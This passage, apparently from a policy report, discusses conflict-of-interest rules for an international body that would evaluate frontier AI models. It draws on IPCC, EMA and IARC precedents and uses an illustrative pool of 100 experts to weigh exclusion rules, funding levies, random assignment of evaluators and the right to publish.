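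The IPCC has no cooling-off period. It treats a pending job application as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying. The EMA requires members to report any intention to work for a company, even before they sign a contract, and then bars them from all EMA activities. Neither rule would catch an evaluator who has been lenient for two years in the hope of a job offer, as the patent examiners in the previous section seem to have been.

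IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended a shorter restriction, under which working group members would refrain from paid consulting and court testimony on the topic until IARC had published its conclusions. An AI body could copy this without losing much expertise, because evaluators would know when the restriction ended and could return to industry afterwards.

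An AI body that imposed a three-year wait would lose most of an engineer's up-to-date knowledge of her former employer's models, but the EMA's approach would at least let her work on other companies' models straight away.

### What exclusion costs in a pool of 100 experts

Exclusion bars people with a given tie from the work completely. WHO, for example, excludes staff on loan from companies. This is the surest way to remove the conflict, but someone has to decide which ties count. In a 2023 case about a cancer drug, the Court of Justice overturned a lower EU court's ruling that had equated experts from a university hospital with employees of a pharmaceutical company, according to IEU Monitoring (2023). The EMA now treats a university unit that makes medicines much like a company, but not the rest of the university. An AI body could apply the same distinction to a university laboratory that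 sells models.

People in medicine disagree about whether the EMA's current rules exclude too many experts. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, warned that strict interpretations could worsen staff shortages as research becomes more specialised (reported in Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*). Drug companies have an interest in friendlier experts, but the patients' federation EFA (2025) raised a similar concern, because few patients have the knowledge to take part and those who do have often advised companies on what patients need. Health Action International (2024), which campaigns on access to medicines, wanted the agency to aim for the highest standard. The EMA received 35 comments and made no major changes.

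An example shows how much expertise exclusion could remove in AI. Suppose that 100 people in the world are qualified to help assess frontier models. Three developers, A, B and C, employ 20 each. Another 15 receive money from developers in other ways or own shares in them, and 25 have no current tie to a developer. Suppose also that 30 of the 100 specialise in elicitation: seven at each developer, three among the 15, and six among the 25. Those six all left a developer in the past three years, two from each.

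The institution has to decide whether A's new model passes the cyber test. The table shows how many people remain as the institution adds each rule to the earlier ones.

| Who may not take part | Experts left | Elicitation specialists left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is barred | 100 | 30 |
| A's staff | 80 | 23 |
| B's and C's staff too | 40 | 9 |
| Everyone else with a current tie | 25 | 6 |
| People who left A in the past three years | 23 | 4 |
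| People who left B or C in the past three years | 19 | 0 |

Barring A's staff loses little expertise and is clearly necessary. Barring B's and C's staff halves the remaining pool, but the Hopveus case shows why the institution might have to do it, since both companies would gain if A's model failed. The last two rules hardly reduce the total, but they remove every remaining elicitation specialist. An institution that looked only at the totals in the first column would miss that loss.

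The numbers are invented, and the real pool may be larger or have a different mix. But the problem will arise wherever the rarest skill comes mainly from working at a developer. Some eligible people will also decline. If one in five of the 25 people without ties accepted, the institution would have a team of five.

It makes sense, then, to vary the rules with the task:

| Task | Rule | Possible pool |
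|---|---|---|
| Building public test software | Disclosure | 100 |
| Criticising a draft method or giving evidence about a model | Disclosure, and no vote | 100 |
| Drafting a general test method | No developers' employees, and a cap on other ties | 40 |
| Setting a risk threshold | No current ties | 25 |
| Judging A's model | No current ties, and nobody who left A in the past three years | 23 |

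The institution can be lenient about software because anyone can inspect published code and correct it. It should be strictest about the decision on A's model, because A gains a great deal from a favourable answer and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Four elicitation specialists would still be eligible to take part in that decision, and they could question A's engineers as witnesses. Even ICCL, which wanted everyone with a conflict kept off the EU's scientific panel, suggested considering conflicted experts for the separate advisory forum if there were too few independent ones.

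If none of the four were available, the institution would need an exception. The IPCC allows an author with an unresolved conflict to continue if her contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable. Its committee must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception, although it keeps other declarations secret. An AI body could use such a rule to bring in one of the two people who had left A. It should count how often it does this, because an exception for every evaluation would mean the normal rule wasn't working.

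### Rules for the institution itself

Even if none of its staff have ties to developers, an institution can depend on them for donations, which they can withdraw. A compulsory levy removes this threat because companies must pay regardless of what the institution decides. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, gets most of its money from a mandatory fee on publicly traded companies and brokers, so it doesn't rely on gifts from the audit firms it inspects.

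An international body can't tax anyone, so its member states would have to collect the levy. They could do this even without the United States, by charging developers on sales in their own markets. A levy of 0.1 percent on $40 billion of annual sales would raise $40 million. But the body would lose income whenever it kept a popular model off the market. Member states could avoid this by setting a fixed total and dividing it among developers by their share of sales.

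**Random assignment** stops a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. It was one of the changes that together made auditors far more honest in the Gujarat pollution trial. Suppose six organisations are qualified to test cyber capability and two of them have contracts with A. The institution would draw one of the other four by lot and pay it from the levy. The evaluator might still hope for private work from A later, so the rules should ban such work for about a year. But a lottery won't achieve much if only two groups can test for biological risks.

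Random assignment also makes a **right to publish** more useful. The right stops a developer from suppressing a bad result, but an evaluator that needs another invitation may still soften its report, a pressure that METR acknowledged after its visits to OpenAI. If the institution issued the invitations, evaluators would have less reason to soften their reports. The institution could adopt Anthropic's terms with METR, which allow narrow redactions but no veto. Companies may still share less with evaluators who can publish, so the right to publish works best alongside a right to records.

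**Separating those who advise from those who decide** does not always keep a conflict of interest from affecting the decision. The IPCC asks people who help write a report not to approve the same text on behalf of a government. In the Hopveus case, the EMA's experts advised and the Commission decided, yet the court annulled the decision because a conflict of interest had already affected the advice. An AI body likewise couldn't make a biased evaluation reliable by sending it to a neutral council, particularly if nobody on the council could judge the evaluation.

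### Conflicts that rules aimed at companies miss

The EMA's policy covers experts' interests in companies and research organisations, but not whether they favour their own country's industry. An AI institution couldn't ignore that bias, because governments regard frontier models as economic and military assets. Even without owning shares in any developer, an official from A's home country might want A's model to pass, while an official from a country with a rival developer might want it to fail.

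Excluding people by nationality would remove too much expertise. If 15 of the 25 experts without company ties came from A's home country, only ten would remain, probably including few elicitation specialists. The institution could instead bar current government employees from judging models from their own country and use mixed teams for everyone else. There is a precedent for declaring official posts in government agencies, since the IPCC's form covers them. But Oweke points out that the IPCC's member governments set its conflict-of-interest rules. Governments that did the same for an AI body would have little reason to be strict with their own officials.

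Disclosure rules can also miss philanthropic funding. The EMA counts a grant to an expert's institution as an interest only if a company paid for it. Under that definition, a researcher might have nothing to declare even if her salary came from a foundation that had invested in an AI developer or campaigned to stop AI development.

Barring everyone with such funding would be excessive, because independent evaluators need money and many of the 25 experts without company ties probably rely on donors. The share of a researcher's funding that comes from one donor matters. At IARC's 2018 meeting, Weihsueh Chiu of Texas A&M University declared that less than 1 percent of his research support came from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and he took part as a full member. A researcher who gets 80 percent of her funding from one donor is in much the same position as an employee,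 and the institution should treat her as one when that donor has a stake in the decision.

Experts may also have **taken public positions**. The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. Under its policy, an expert who holds such a view but gains nothing from it has no conflict, and the IPCC deals with the bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another. IARC's declarations covered financial interests in 2018, but by 2024 they also included public statements on the subject of the meeting, according to IARC (2024).

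About 400 scientists signed October's call for containment standards. Barring them all from work on containment would exclude many of the people who have thought about it most, and leave only people who have taken no public position. When a group is writing a general standard, it is better to include members with opposing views. This works less well for a decision about one model, because someone who has publicly demanded a ban on the model, or assured the press that it is harmless, would find it embarrassing to change her mind. She should not help decide whether it passes.

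Experts can also be attached to their own methods. A background paper from the IPCC (2018) reports that an outside review suggested the IPCC consider whether authors would be reviewing their own work. This conflict will be common in a field with so few evaluators, because the person who knows most about a test is often the person who invented it. The inventor could explain the test to the drafting group and answer critics, but someone else should decide whether it goes into the standard.
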